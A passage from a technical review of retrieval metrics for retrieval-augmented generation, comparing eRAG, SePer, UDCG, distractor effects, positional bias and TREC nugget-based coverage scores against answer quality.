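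The answer-string rule is a fairer comparison for eRAG because it also uses the reference answer. Its best result on Natural Questions was 0.361, which is 0.168 lower than eRAG's. That result used MRR instead of precision.

These correlations are calculated over single questions, and they are hard to interpret when an answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose a metric gives four questions scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the model gets the first two wrong and the last two right. The metric has scored every right answer above every wrong one, but the usual τ with a correction for ties is only 4/√(6 × 4), or 0.82, because two of the six pairs have equal outcomes. With thousands of questions, half of them answered correctly, the maximum is about 0.71 for a metric that never gives two questions the same score. Precision does produce ties, so its maximum is somewhat higher. eRAG's 0.529 is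 therefore better than it looks, but this limit can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.529 and 0.163. The correlations also don't show how well eRAG would choose between retrievers.

### Passages that answer only together

The correlation fell as Salemi and Zamani gave the model more passages. They attribute this to the metrics, which score each passage independently although the model draws on all of them. With ten passages, eRAG's correlation was also slightly higher for Fusion-in-Decoder than for a model that received the passages joined in one prompt, as is usual today.

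Grading each passage on its own should fail most clearly when an answer needs two passages. Suppose a user asks how long Jupiter's largest moon takes to circle the planet. One passage states that Ganymede is the largest moon, and another gives Ganymede's period without mentioning its size. A model that relies on the text can't answer from either passage alone, so eRAG labels both 0 and gives the pair the lowest possible score, even though together they contain the answer. *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) gives a real example from HotpotQA in which one passage seems useless until the reader has seen the other.

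It is therefore surprising that eRAG's precision had its highest correlation on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to need two paragraphs. Some of them can be answered from one passage, and T5-small, a small model, may have been poor at combining two. If it mostly succeeded on the questions that one passage could answer, eRAG would predict its successes well. The weakness would show more with a model that is better at combining evidence.

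Jain and Garimella tried to fix this by labelling passages in context. OpenAI's o1 reasoned through each question and cited the passages it used, and GPT-4o then rated each passage from 1 to 5 by its role in that reasoning. A small model trained on the ratings put far more gold passages in its top two than GPT-4o did when ranking by relevance. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions with two to four steps, its Precision@2 was 62% against 46%. But the higher precision did not improve the answers, of which 68.5% were exactly correct against 69.0% with GPT-4o's ranking. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving Complementary Evidence for Multi-Hop RAG with Semantic Gain Graphs*, work on the retriever instead. A language model estimates how much relevant new information one passage adds to another, and the retriever uses those estimates to find passages that complete the ones it already has.

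eRAG's precision, like precision with ordinary labels, gives full credit to passages that repeat each other. A high eRAG score therefore doesn't show that the answer would change if any one passage were missing from the full prompt.

### Answers the model already knew

eRAG also never checks what the model would have answered with no passage at all. If the model knows that Galileo discovered the moons, it may answer correctly when given a passage about Saturn's rings, and that passage gets a label of 1. A list of five such passages has a precision of 1.0. The final answer will probably be correct as well, so questions like this raise the correlation between eRAG and answer quality even though retrieval contributed nothing. This is the same trap as Brabant's hypothetical metric that measures only how easy a question is.

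T5-small probably stored too few facts for this to matter much in 2024, but larger models store many more. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 76% of TriviaQA questions and 36% of Natural Questions with no passages. eRAG also did worse than ordinary nDCG in a later test by Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*. Their test scored single-passage answers by word overlap and counted final answers as correct only if a relevant passage was in the prompt.

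The obvious remedy is to subtract the score without retrieval. Zhang and colleagues define the utility of passage d for model M on question q as:

- Utility = accuracy of M's answer to q with d − accuracy of M's answer to q without any passage

The passage about Saturn's rings now scores 0. So does a perfect passage on Galileo, because the model already answers correctly without it. These scores are reasonable for measuring a passage's effect on accuracy, but a passage that scores 0 may still be the right one to cite, since a reader can use it to check the answer.

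### Labels that fit one model

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to label passages for Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. On Natural Questions and a set of Bing searches, only about half of the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence were useful to a given model. Sometimes the model could already answer the question without the passage, and sometimes it failed to use the passage. The human-marked passages that helped were more predictable to the model as text, which suggests that a passage's usefulness depends partly on how easily the model can read it.

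Each model answered best with the passages labelled as useful to it, next best with the human-marked ones, and worst with those labelled for another model. On Natural Questions, Llama got 80% right with its own passages and 70% with the human-marked ones. Much of this advantage is built in, because Zhang and colleagues chose each model's passages by checking which ones produced correct answers to the same questions. The poor transfer between models is more informative, because it means a company that replaces its answering model can't assume that its old eRAG labels still apply. Human labels are a decent second choice for every model tested. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a tutorial on retrieval for language models, describes the same trade-off between fitting one model closely and working for many.

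### SePer and the model's degree of belief

A label of right or wrong also hides partial progress. A passage might make the correct answer much more likely without making it the model's first choice. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, therefore measure how far the retrieved text raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer:

- Utility = P(correct answer | question and retrieved text) − P(correct answer | question)

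To estimate each probability, they sample ten answers from the model. A separate, smaller model rates how well each answer matches the reference in meaning, so "nearly 17 days" can count as "16.7 days". The estimate is the total weight of the matching answers, where more likely answers count for more. If the answers are all equally likely, and three of ten are correct without the text and nine of ten with it, the utility is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

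SePer gives no credit for what the model already knew, and it can score a set of passages together, so it avoids two of eRAG's main faults. It can also detect the contribution of the Ganymede passage, which helps only a little by itself. However, it requires 20 sampled answers for each question, and the result still depends on the model.

Dai and colleagues tested SePer with Llama 2 7B, after removing questions that the model could already answer. They gave human-marked evidence a utility of 1 and irrelevant passages a utility of 0. On Natural Questions, the Pearson correlation with these values was 0.77 for SePer, 0.45 for the change in exact-match accuracy, and 0.69 for the change in word overlap, which takes much less computation than SePer. On four datasets with multi-step questions, SePer's correlation was between 0.46 and 0.66. For these datasets, they assumed that every step contributes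 equally, which is doubtful when one passage is useless without another. They also judged a measure of usefulness to a model by its agreement with human labels, which is slightly at odds with the purpose of the test. Zhang and colleagues' results give reason to expect human labels and usefulness to a model to differ, even when both are measured accurately.

### Predicting whether retrieval will help

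eRAG and SePer both need a reference answer, which a system in use doesn't have. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to predict the benefit of retrieval without one, using Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. With two passages in the prompt, their best combinations of signals had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.26 with the gain from retrieval, compared with 0.40 for the quality of the final answer. The signals available before the model answered became less accurate as the number of passages grew.

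The gain is harder to predict because it depends on what the model can already answer without retrieval. For example, when asked who won the most NBA MVP awards, the model correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" without a passage. It got the answer wrong when given a relevant passage about a player who had won "the award a record six times", because the passage left out the player's name.

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, had more success by training their predictors on 24,000 questions from each of three datasets. Predictors that used only the question and word statistics from the collection had correlations close to zero. The best predictor used the passages and the model's answers with and without retrieval, and its correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.89. It saves no work, because the model must write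 both answers first. A predictor that needs less computation used the model's internal state from before the model wrote anything, and its correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.61.

Retrieval lowered answer quality for more than 30% of HotpotQA questions, though many of the changes were close to zero. Dado and colleagues used the predictor that needs less computation to decide when a 10-billion-parameter model should use the retrieved passages. With GPT-4o as the judge, average answer quality on TriviaQA was 0.764 when the model used retrieval for every question and 0.782 when the predictor decided. A perfect choice for each question would have given 0.821. On HotpotQA, the improvement was not statistically significant.

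## UDCG, a score that subtracts for misleading passages

A retrieved passage can make an answer worse if it is on the right topic but lacks the answer. If a user asks how long Callisto takes to circle Jupiter and the retriever returns a passage with Ganymede's period, the model may copy the wrong number. Precision, MRR and nDCG score this passage the same as one on Saturn's rings, which is unlikely to mislead a model. eRAG grades each passage by the answer the model produces from it, but it also gives both passages a 0 if the model answers wrongly from the first and declines to answer from the second.

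Trappolini and colleagues object to this, and to how MRR and nDCG reduce credit with rank, as if the model were a person scrolling down a list. They propose Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), which subtracts points for misleading passages and, in its simplest form, ignores rank.

They ran one experiment for each objection. In the first, six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered questions using one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. The models answered 81% to 90% of the questions correctly when the irrelevant passages were weak distractors, which rarely mislead a model, and 76% to 84% when they were hard distractors, which usually do. Each model's accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, but the classical metrics are the same in both conditions.

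In the second experiment, they moved a single relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones. The model they tested, Qwen 2.5 7B, was more accurate when the relevant passage was at either end of the list than when it was in the middle. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the same model in a similar test with five passages. The first two rows of the table follow from the formulas.

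| Position of the relevant passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| nDCG@5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The model was most accurate with the relevant passage in fifth place, right before the question, where both search metrics are lowest. Accuracy varied by less than 4 points, while reciprocal rank fell by 80%.

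### On the topic but without the answer

Interest in distractors grew after *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) tested how passages with different relationships to the question affected a model's answers. For a question about the color of Napoleon's horse, its example of a distractor is a passage about the color of Joséphine's horse. Llama 2 7B answered 56% of questions correctly when given only the gold passage. Adding one distractor lowered this to 43–46%, and adding 18 lowered it to 18–38%, depending on where the gold passage was.

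The same paper also found, more surprisingly, that adding passages picked at random from Wikipedia could raise accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced this gain in *The Powerless Noise* and traced most of it to the prompt. The original setup asked for at most five tokens, cut the output off at 15 and didn't use the chat format that the models were trained on. Under these conditions, Llama 3 8B scored 15% with the gold passage alone and 69% with 12 random passages added. But with the gold passage alone, 74% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. With the chat format, a clearer instruction and room for 100 tokens, it scored 87% with the gold passage alone and 85% with 14 random passages added.

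*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026), by contrast, reports that recent models still gained from random passages and that average relevance correlated negatively with accuracy. However, it used the 2024 setup, so the same output problems may explain these results. This evidence is not reliable enough to justify padding a prompt with random text.

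The harm from distractors has held up better. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure it by giving a model one irrelevant passage and telling it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer:

- Distracting effect = 1 − P(model abstains | question and passage)

A passage counts as a hard distractor if its score is above 0.8 and as a weak one if its score is below 0.2. Adding one hard distractor next to the gold passage lowered the accuracy of seven models by 6 to 11 points, while adding a weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5 points. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, still lost 6 points to a hard distractor. Current frontier models may be harder to mislead, but none of these experiments included one.

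In one of the paper's examples, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distractor written by a language model says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B read this distractor after the gold passage and answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When the second passage instead described other Willie Nelson songs in other films, the model answered correctly.

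The rankings of passages by distracting effect were very similar across the models tested, which suggests that developers could reuse the scores when they change models. But a passage's score can differ a lot between models. The *Smokey* passage scored 1.00 for Falcon 3 3B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Better retrieval tends to bring more distracting irrelevant passages. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the list were the most distracting, and that adding a reranker, a second program that reorders the candidates, made those in the top five even more distracting. This is plausible because the irrelevant passages that a good retriever ranks near the top closely resemble answers. In the 2025 tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the ten passages that a dense retriever ranked highest. If a new retriever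 raises precision, the benefit may therefore be smaller than expected, because the remaining irrelevant passages are more distracting.

### The formula

UDCG extends the distracting effect to relevant passages by giving it a sign:

- Utility of a relevant passage = P(model answers | question and passage)
- Utility of an irrelevant passage = −P(model answers | question and passage)

Here "answers" means anything other than abstaining. Trappolini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet decide which passages were relevant, using the reference answer, except on one dataset that came with labels. UDCG therefore still needs relevance labels. For a list of k passages, the simple version is:

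- UDCG = σ(sum of positive utilities ÷ k + ⅓ × sum of negative utilities ÷ k)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Trappolini and colleagues set the weight on distraction to one third because it worked well across their models and datasets. At that weight, three completely misleading passages cancel out one perfectly useful passage.

Suppose the question is "How long does Callisto take to circle Jupiter?" and the retriever returns these five passages:

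| Rank | Passage | Relevant? | P(model answers) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sentence giving Callisto's period | Yes | 0.95 | +0.95 |
| 2 | Ganymede's period | No | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| 3 | A badly formatted table of all four moons' periods | Yes | 0.55 | +0.55 |
| 4 | Callisto's craters | No | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 5 | The Galileo spacecraft's orbits of Jupiter | No | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The positive utilities sum to 1.50, or 0.30 per passage. The negative ones sum to −1.20, or −0.24 per passage, and a third of that is −0.08. Adding 0.30 and −0.08 gives 0.22, and σ(0.22) is 0.555. Replacing the Ganymede passage with one on Saturn's rings that has a utility of 0 would raise UDCG to 0.569, while precision would stay at 0.40 and reciprocal rank at 1.00. The rise looks small because the formula produces values only between about 0.42 and 0.73, but this narrow range doesn't affect a rank correlation,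 which uses only the order of the scores.

UDCG gives the third passage +0.55 even when the model reads the wrong row of the table and answers incorrectly, because the formula depends only on whether the model answers. eRAG would give the passage 0 in that case. Trappolini and colleagues assume that a model with a single relevant passage either answers correctly or abstains, and they saw no exceptions in preliminary tests. The assumption is reasonable for a plain sentence that states the answer but less so for tables or long technical passages.

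The weight on distraction can also be too heavy. Take a list with one relevant passage of utility 0.95 and four hard distractors of −0.90 each. The total is 0.19 − 0.24 = −0.05, and UDCG is 0.488. Five harmless passages of −0.05 each get 0.496, so the list without the answer scores higher than the list with it. In the first experiment, models answered about four out of five questions correctly from lists with one relevant passage and four hard distractors. With five passages and a relevant passage of utility 1, any distraction weight below one quarter would prevent this misranking. Lists with four hard distractors are probably uncommon, so the error may have little effect on average results.

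A second version of UDCG learns its weights from data. Each position in the list has one weight for relevant passages and another for irrelevant ones, so a list of five passages has ten weights. This version can therefore account for a model that is influenced more by passages at the start or end of the prompt.

### How well UDCG predicts answers

To test UDCG, Trappolini and colleagues made ten different sets of five passages for each question, drawn at random from a retriever's top 25 results. They had a model answer the question once with each set, then ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, abstentions second and wrong answers last. They used Spearman's ρ to compare this ranking with each metric's. Every comparison is between sets for the same question, so a metric can't do well just by detecting which questions are easy. Brabant's test of RAG toolkits lacked this safeguard.

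Six models and five datasets give 30 correlations for each metric. The table gives their average and range.

| Metric | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRAG | 0.18 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| MRR | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| nDCG | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Hit rate | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| UDCG, simple version | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| UDCG, learned weights | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

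The simple version beat all the classical metrics in 28 of the 30 cases, and hit rate narrowly beat it in the other two. The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 36% over traditional metrics, which it also describes as a 10-point average gain over nDCG. The 10 points match the published correlations, but a rise from 0.54 to 0.64 is about 18%, not 36%. The gain over precision is about 11%.

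Precision, which does not discount for rank, predicted better than both MRR and nDCG in all 30 cases. Learning a separate weight for each position barely improved the prediction (0.643 against 0.640). *Less is More for RAG* (2026) gives further reason to doubt rank-based scores. It kept Qwen 2.5 7B and its prompt fixed and changed only how five candidate passages were ordered and selected. It found that nDCG did not reliably predict answer quality, especially when the model received all five passages rather than one.

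Further tests on Natural Questions separate the effects of UDCG's parts. The average correlation over the six models was 0.52 for nDCG and 0.55 for precision. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with the probability that the model answers raised the correlation to 0.58, and subtracting for distractors raised it to 0.61. The subtraction, which distinguishes UDCG from other metrics, therefore contributed about half of UDCG's lead over precision.

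Trappolini and colleagues also tested whether the utilities are good for choosing passages. They took the top 25 passages for each of 1,000 questions per dataset and picked the best five by utility, by ordinary relevance labels or by eRAG's labels. This is an oracle test, because the labels depend on the reference answer, which a working system wouldn't have. Picking by utility instead of relevance raised the share of correct answers by only 1 to 2 points, but it cut wrong answers from an average of 12.7% to 6.4%, mostly because the models abstained more often. Fewer wrong answers would matter a great deal in medicine or law. However, part of the result comes from the method itself, which fills the remaining places with irrelevant passages from which the same model had already declined to answer.

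### What the test builds in

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference and the prompt contained at least one relevant passage. Trappolini and colleagues sensibly wanted to exclude answers from memory and reward models that abstain when the evidence is missing, but this rule makes correctness depend partly on the relevance labels. Half of the passage sets had no relevant passage, so no answer from them could count as correct. Precision, MRR and nDCG all score these sets 0, and UDCG scores them at most 0.5. Any metric based on the relevance labels therefore gets part of the ranking of passage sets right automatically.

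This means that a correlation of 0.64 overstates how well UDCG would predict plain accuracy, especially for a model that knows many of the answers. It doesn't explain UDCG's lead over precision, because both use the same labels. The rule also doesn't show that a correct answer came from the passage rather than from memory.

The random sampling is another limitation. A real retriever passes on its top five passages, while five drawn at random from the top 25 have an average rank of 13. Sampling gives a useful spread of good and bad sets, but a developer choosing between two good retrievers would be comparing much more similar lists. The number of questions may also be small, since the 500 combinations of a question and a set of passages in each test set would cover only 50 questions if each question had ten sets.

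UDCG takes fairly little compute once the relevance labels exist. The model processes each passage separately and needs to produce only the probabilities for its first token, whereas eRAG needs a full answer for each passage. But UDCG can't be computed with commercial models whose providers return only text, because it needs those probabilities. The utilities also depend on the instruction to abstain. If a model answers from memory instead, every irrelevant passage will look distracting. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the distracting effect only to compare passages for the same question. A developer who averages UDCG over many questions to grade a retriever goes beyond that use.

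### Why eRAG lost this time

eRAG had the highest correlations in the experiment by Salemi and Zamani and by far the lowest here, with six of its 30 values below zero. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the models, the scoring of answers and what the correlation compares.

Salemi and Zamani calculated correlations across questions, so differences in question difficulty could raise eRAG's correlation regardless of retrieval quality. Trappolini and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing lists for the same question, which probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results.

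What the models remember from training also matters more here, because they are far larger than T5-small. When a model answers from memory, eRAG credits the irrelevant passage it was given, but the new test gives no credit. In the oracle test, only 71% to 77% of the sets picked with eRAG's labels contained a relevant passage, although one was available for 87% of the questions.

The way single-passage answers were scored probably hurt eRAG as well. Trappolini and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. If the reference is "16.7 days", the wrong answer "12 days" gets partial credit for the word "days", while an abstention gets none. A misleading passage can then score higher than a harmless one, the reverse of the order the test rewards. This could explain the negative correlations. eRAG's original test used exact match on its question-answering datasets,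 so "12 days" would score 0. The models in that test also had no option to abstain.

Trappolini and colleagues attribute eRAG's poor results to the word-overlap score and the lack of a penalty for distractors. Both explanations are plausible, but the word-overlap score is a fault of this setup, since eRAG can use any measure of answer quality. A fairer comparison would grade the single-passage answers with the same model judge as the final answers and report results with and without the rule on relevant passages. The new results are good evidence against using eRAG with word overlap for systems that should abstain, but weaker evidence against grading passages by the answers a model produces from them.

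### Does position still matter?

The U-shaped curve became well known through a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, who called the effect "lost in the middle". GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the passage with the answer was in the middle of the prompt. This led some engineers to put the best passages at the beginning and end.

Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) found that such rearrangement doesn't help much with real search results. In controlled tests with one relevant passage, position changed accuracy by up to 5 points. But when they gave four models the top five passages from a retriever, no ordering did significantly better than a random one. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy was between 74.3% and 75.5% with every ordering. They attribute this to hard distractors, which also do more damage at the beginning and end of the prompt. Since retrievers rank both relevant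 passages and hard distractors highly, moving the top results to those positions increases the influence of both.

*Lost at the End* (2026), a paper on question answering with images, notes that the direction of position bias varies between model families and that earlier work found the bias stronger in Qwen 2.5 7B than in the Llama 3 family. Trappolini and colleagues used only the Qwen model for their moved-passage test, so their curve is probably steeper than it would be for many other models.

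For newer models, the position of the answer has only a small effect in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions. The gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. With 500 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of a point or two. The bias was often larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. The other 19 documents were chosen at random from the same dataset, so the test doesn't measure how position interacts with hard distractors.

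The gaps shrank further when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with this reasoning than without it. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. Longer reasoning may therefore also reduce the harm from distractors, though the experiment wasn't designed to measure that. Longer reasoning would also make UDCG harder to calculate, because the model's first token would no longer show whether it will answer or abstain. A developer would have to generate the full response, perhaps several times for each passage, and count the abstentions.

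## Retrieval scores and answer coverage in the TREC report-writing tasks

Most of the tests so far used questions with one short answer. Someone who asks how African rulers contributed to the Atlantic slave trade needs many separate facts, and a report can be accurate while leaving out most of them. In 2024, TREC, a long-running series of shared retrieval tests, included two tasks in which systems had to search a large collection and write reports or long answers with citations. The results are the best evidence so far that a retrieval score can predict the quality of what a model writes.

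### Counting the facts in a report

TREC grades these texts by counting nuggets, the single facts that a good answer should contain. Its question-answering track introduced the method in 2003. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how the 2024 RAG track used it:

1. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists up to 20 nuggets.
2. The assessor marks each nugget as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential.
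3. The assessor reads each submitted answer and decides whether it contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all.
4. The main score, strict vital recall, is the number of vital nuggets that the answer fully contains divided by the number of vital nuggets on the list.

For the question about African rulers, one vital nugget is that they sold slaves to European traders, and another is that they formed alliances with those traders. An answer that contains three of five vital nuggets scores 0.6. Assessors match nuggets by meaning rather than wording. False or irrelevant sentences don't lower the score.

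Writing the nuggets for one topic took an assessor about two and a half hours, and editing a list drafted by GPT-4o took about one hour. Pradeep and colleagues therefore tested a fully automatic version. Its rankings of whole submissions agreed well with those from human scoring, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89 when people had edited the nuggets and 0.73 when they had written them from scratch. On single topics, the average τ was only 0.36 to 0.54, so they consider the automatic version inadequate for finding faults in individual answers.

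A coverage score also depends heavily on the list of nuggets. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in the 2026 track that covered 46% of the vital nuggets on the manual lists but only 8% of those on the automatic lists. Researchers can use coverage to compare systems on the same list, but a score such as 46% means little by itself.

### Scoring a ranked list by its facts

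The same nuggets can be used to grade a retriever, once someone has recorded which passages contain which nuggets. The simplest such score is subtopic recall:

- Subtopic recall@k = nuggets found in the top k passages ÷ all nuggets for the topic

A second score, α-nDCG, also takes account of order and repetition. It gives a passage one point for each nugget that no earlier passage contained. Each time a nugget appears again, its value is multiplied by 1 − α, where α is often 0.5:

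- Gain of a passage = the sum, over its nuggets, of (1 − α) to the power of the number of earlier passages containing that nugget

The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary nDCG.

Suppose a user asks for the orbital periods of Jupiter's four largest moons. There are four nuggets, one for each moon, and the collection has only these five relevant passages:

| Rank | Orbital periods in the passage | Gain with α = 0.5 |
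|---|---|---|
| 1 | Io | 1.0 |
| 2 | Io again | 0.5 |
| 3 | Europa | 1.0 |
| 4 | Europa again | 0.5 |
| 5 | Ganymede and Callisto | 2.0 |

Precision and nDCG with yes-or-no labels are both 1.0 at any cutoff up to five, because every passage is relevant. But the first three passages contain only two of the four periods, so subtopic recall@3 is 0.5, and a prompt with room for only three passages would leave out the other two periods. Subtopic recall@5 is 1.0, since all four periods are in the list. α-nDCG@5 is 2.80/3.54, or 0.79. The denominator is the score for the best order, which puts the passage on Ganymede and Callisto first and the two repeats last.

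A system can miss most of the relevant documents in a large collection and still find most of the important facts, because the documents often repeat each other. Irankhah and colleagues' system retrieved only 12% of the relevant documents, but on the topics with manual nuggets it had a nugget gain of 0.91. This score credits the facts that the retrieved documents contain and gives facts labelled "vital" twice the weight of those labelled "okay". Most of the relevant documents the system missed would probably have added few new facts.

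*CoverageBench* (2026) gives the main reason to expect these scores to predict report quality: the model cannot include a fact that the retriever missed. This holds for a model that uses only the retrieved text, but a model can also write facts from memory.

### Fifteen retrievers and four ways to write a report

In *Beyond Relevance* (not the tutorial of the same name), Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on both 2024 tasks. In NeuCLIR, systems write reports based on more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. Each of its 19 topics has a paragraph describing the user and what they need, and *Search for Coverage* (2026) counts 7,049 human-made nugget labels for the task. The RAG track has shorter questions, such as why trade-offs matter to the success of a business, and Samuel and colleagues used 55 of them.

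They built 15 retrievers by combining five search methods with three options for reordering the results (none, or one of two rerankers). Each retriever supplied documents to several pipelines, the programs that issue the searches and have a model write the report:

- The one-query pipeline searches once and writes from the results.
- The three-query pipeline adds two queries written by the model.
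- The ten-query pipeline has the model write ten queries, extract facts from the results and group them.
- The iterative pipeline has the model look for gaps in what it has found and search again. Samuel and colleagues ran it only on NeuCLIR because it was expensive.

The same 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the reports. A model judge measured each report's coverage, the share of nuggets that it contained and supported by citing a document containing the same nugget.

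### By topic and by system

Samuel and colleagues calculated the correlation between retrieval scores and coverage in two ways. A topic-level correlation treats each pair of topic and retriever as a separate point, which gives 285 points on NeuCLIR. A system-level correlation first averages each retriever's scores over all topics, which leaves 15 points.

The system-level and topic-level correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose retriever X scores 0.3 on the first topic and 0.7 on the second, and its reports cover 60% and 40% of the nuggets. Retriever Y scores 0.4 and 0.8, and its reports cover 70% and 50%. Y has higher retrieval scores and coverage than X on both topics, so the system-level correlation is 1.0. But the topic-level correlation is −0.76, because the second topic has higher retrieval scores and lower coverage than the first with either retriever.

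The next table gives the topic-level Pearson correlations with coverage. "Relevance nDCG" is ordinary nDCG computed from TREC's document labels, and both scores use the top 20 documents.

| Pipeline | NeuCLIR: α-nDCG | NeuCLIR: relevance nDCG | RAG 2024: α-nDCG | RAG 2024: relevance nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
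| Ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Iterative | 0.33 | −0.02 | – | – |

α-nDCG moderately predicts coverage on NeuCLIR's complex topics, while relevance nDCG barely predicts it. The difference is much smaller on the RAG track's short questions, probably because one very relevant document can often answer most of the question.

The system-level correlations are often higher:

| Pipeline | NeuCLIR: α-nDCG | NeuCLIR: relevance nDCG | RAG 2024: α-nDCG | RAG 2024: relevance nDCG |
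|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Three queries | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ten queries | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Iterative | 0.29 | 0.23 | – | – |

This is the strongest support so far for using retrieval scores as proxies. The tests used realistic retrievers and full reports, and the nuggets came from TREC's assessors. α-nDCG correlated positively with coverage in every combination of task and pipeline.

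The system-level results also give some evidence about whether the model used the documents. Samuel and colleagues kept the topics, the pipeline and the model fixed and changed only the retriever. With one query on NeuCLIR, coverage rose from 45% with plain BM25 to 61% with the best retriever. If the score counted only what was in the report, a model that ignored the documents would not show this pattern.

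However, the score also requires a citation to a document that contains the nugget. If the model writes a fact from memory and the retriever found no document to cite for it, the fact doesn't count. Better retrieval can therefore raise the score without changing what the report says. When a second model judge, MiRAGE, counted facts whether or not the report cited a suitable document, the one-query pipeline's system-level correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.68 for α-nDCG and from 0.85 to 0.69 for relevance nDCG. Retrieval apparently affects the content of the reports as well as their citations, but the link is weaker than the main results suggest.

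### How well the scores separate good retrievers

The advantage of α-nDCG over relevance nDCG mostly disappears at the system level, even on NeuCLIR. With one query, relevance nDCG correlates slightly better with coverage, although its topic-level correlation was only 0.14. This may be because its scores differ between topics for reasons unrelated to coverage, as in the example of X and Y, and averaging over topics removes those differences. These results give no reason to prefer α-nDCG when choosing a retriever for a one-query pipeline.

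Fifteen retrievers are also too few for precise comparisons. A correlation of 0.81 over 15 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.93. Even this interval is too narrow, because many of the retrievers share a search method or reranker and so are not independent.

A few weak retrievers account for much of the high correlation. Calculated from the published scores without the three retrievers with the lowest α-nDCG in each task, the one-query correlation falls from 0.81 to about 0.09 on NeuCLIR and from 0.69 to about 0.06 on RAG 2024. Any correlation tends to shrink when the range of scores narrows, and 12 points leave a lot of uncertainty. Still, α-nDCG identified poor retrievers in this experiment but gave little help in choosing among the good ones, which is the choice most developers face.

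The RAG 2024 labels have another weakness. TREC never recorded which documents contain which nuggets, so a Llama model supplied those labels, and a model from the same family wrote the reports. Samuel and colleagues checked the labels against TREC's relevance judgments. Of the documents the model labeled as containing a nugget, 69% were relevant according to the assessors, and the model found a nugget in 90% of the relevant documents. This agreement is reasonable, but the check doesn't test whether the model matched each document to the right nuggets. Because only one model wrote the reports, it is also unclear whether the correlations would be similar with another.

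### Choosing between versions of the same question

Topic-level correlations combine differences between topics with differences between retrievers, so they don't show directly whether a better list of passages for a given topic produces a better answer. In *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this. They took 56 questions from the 2024 RAG track and had GPT-4o write 30 variants of each. A model then answered every variant using the top five passages retrieved for it.

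The table compares three ways of choosing a variant for each question. The second and third use the true scores, which a working system wouldn't have.

| Choice of variant | BM25: nDCG@5 | BM25: strict nugget score | Dense retriever: nDCG@5 | Dense retriever: strict nugget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.285 | 0.227 | 0.557 | 0.328 |
| Variant with the best nDCG@5 | 0.644 | 0.344 | 0.723 | 0.354 |
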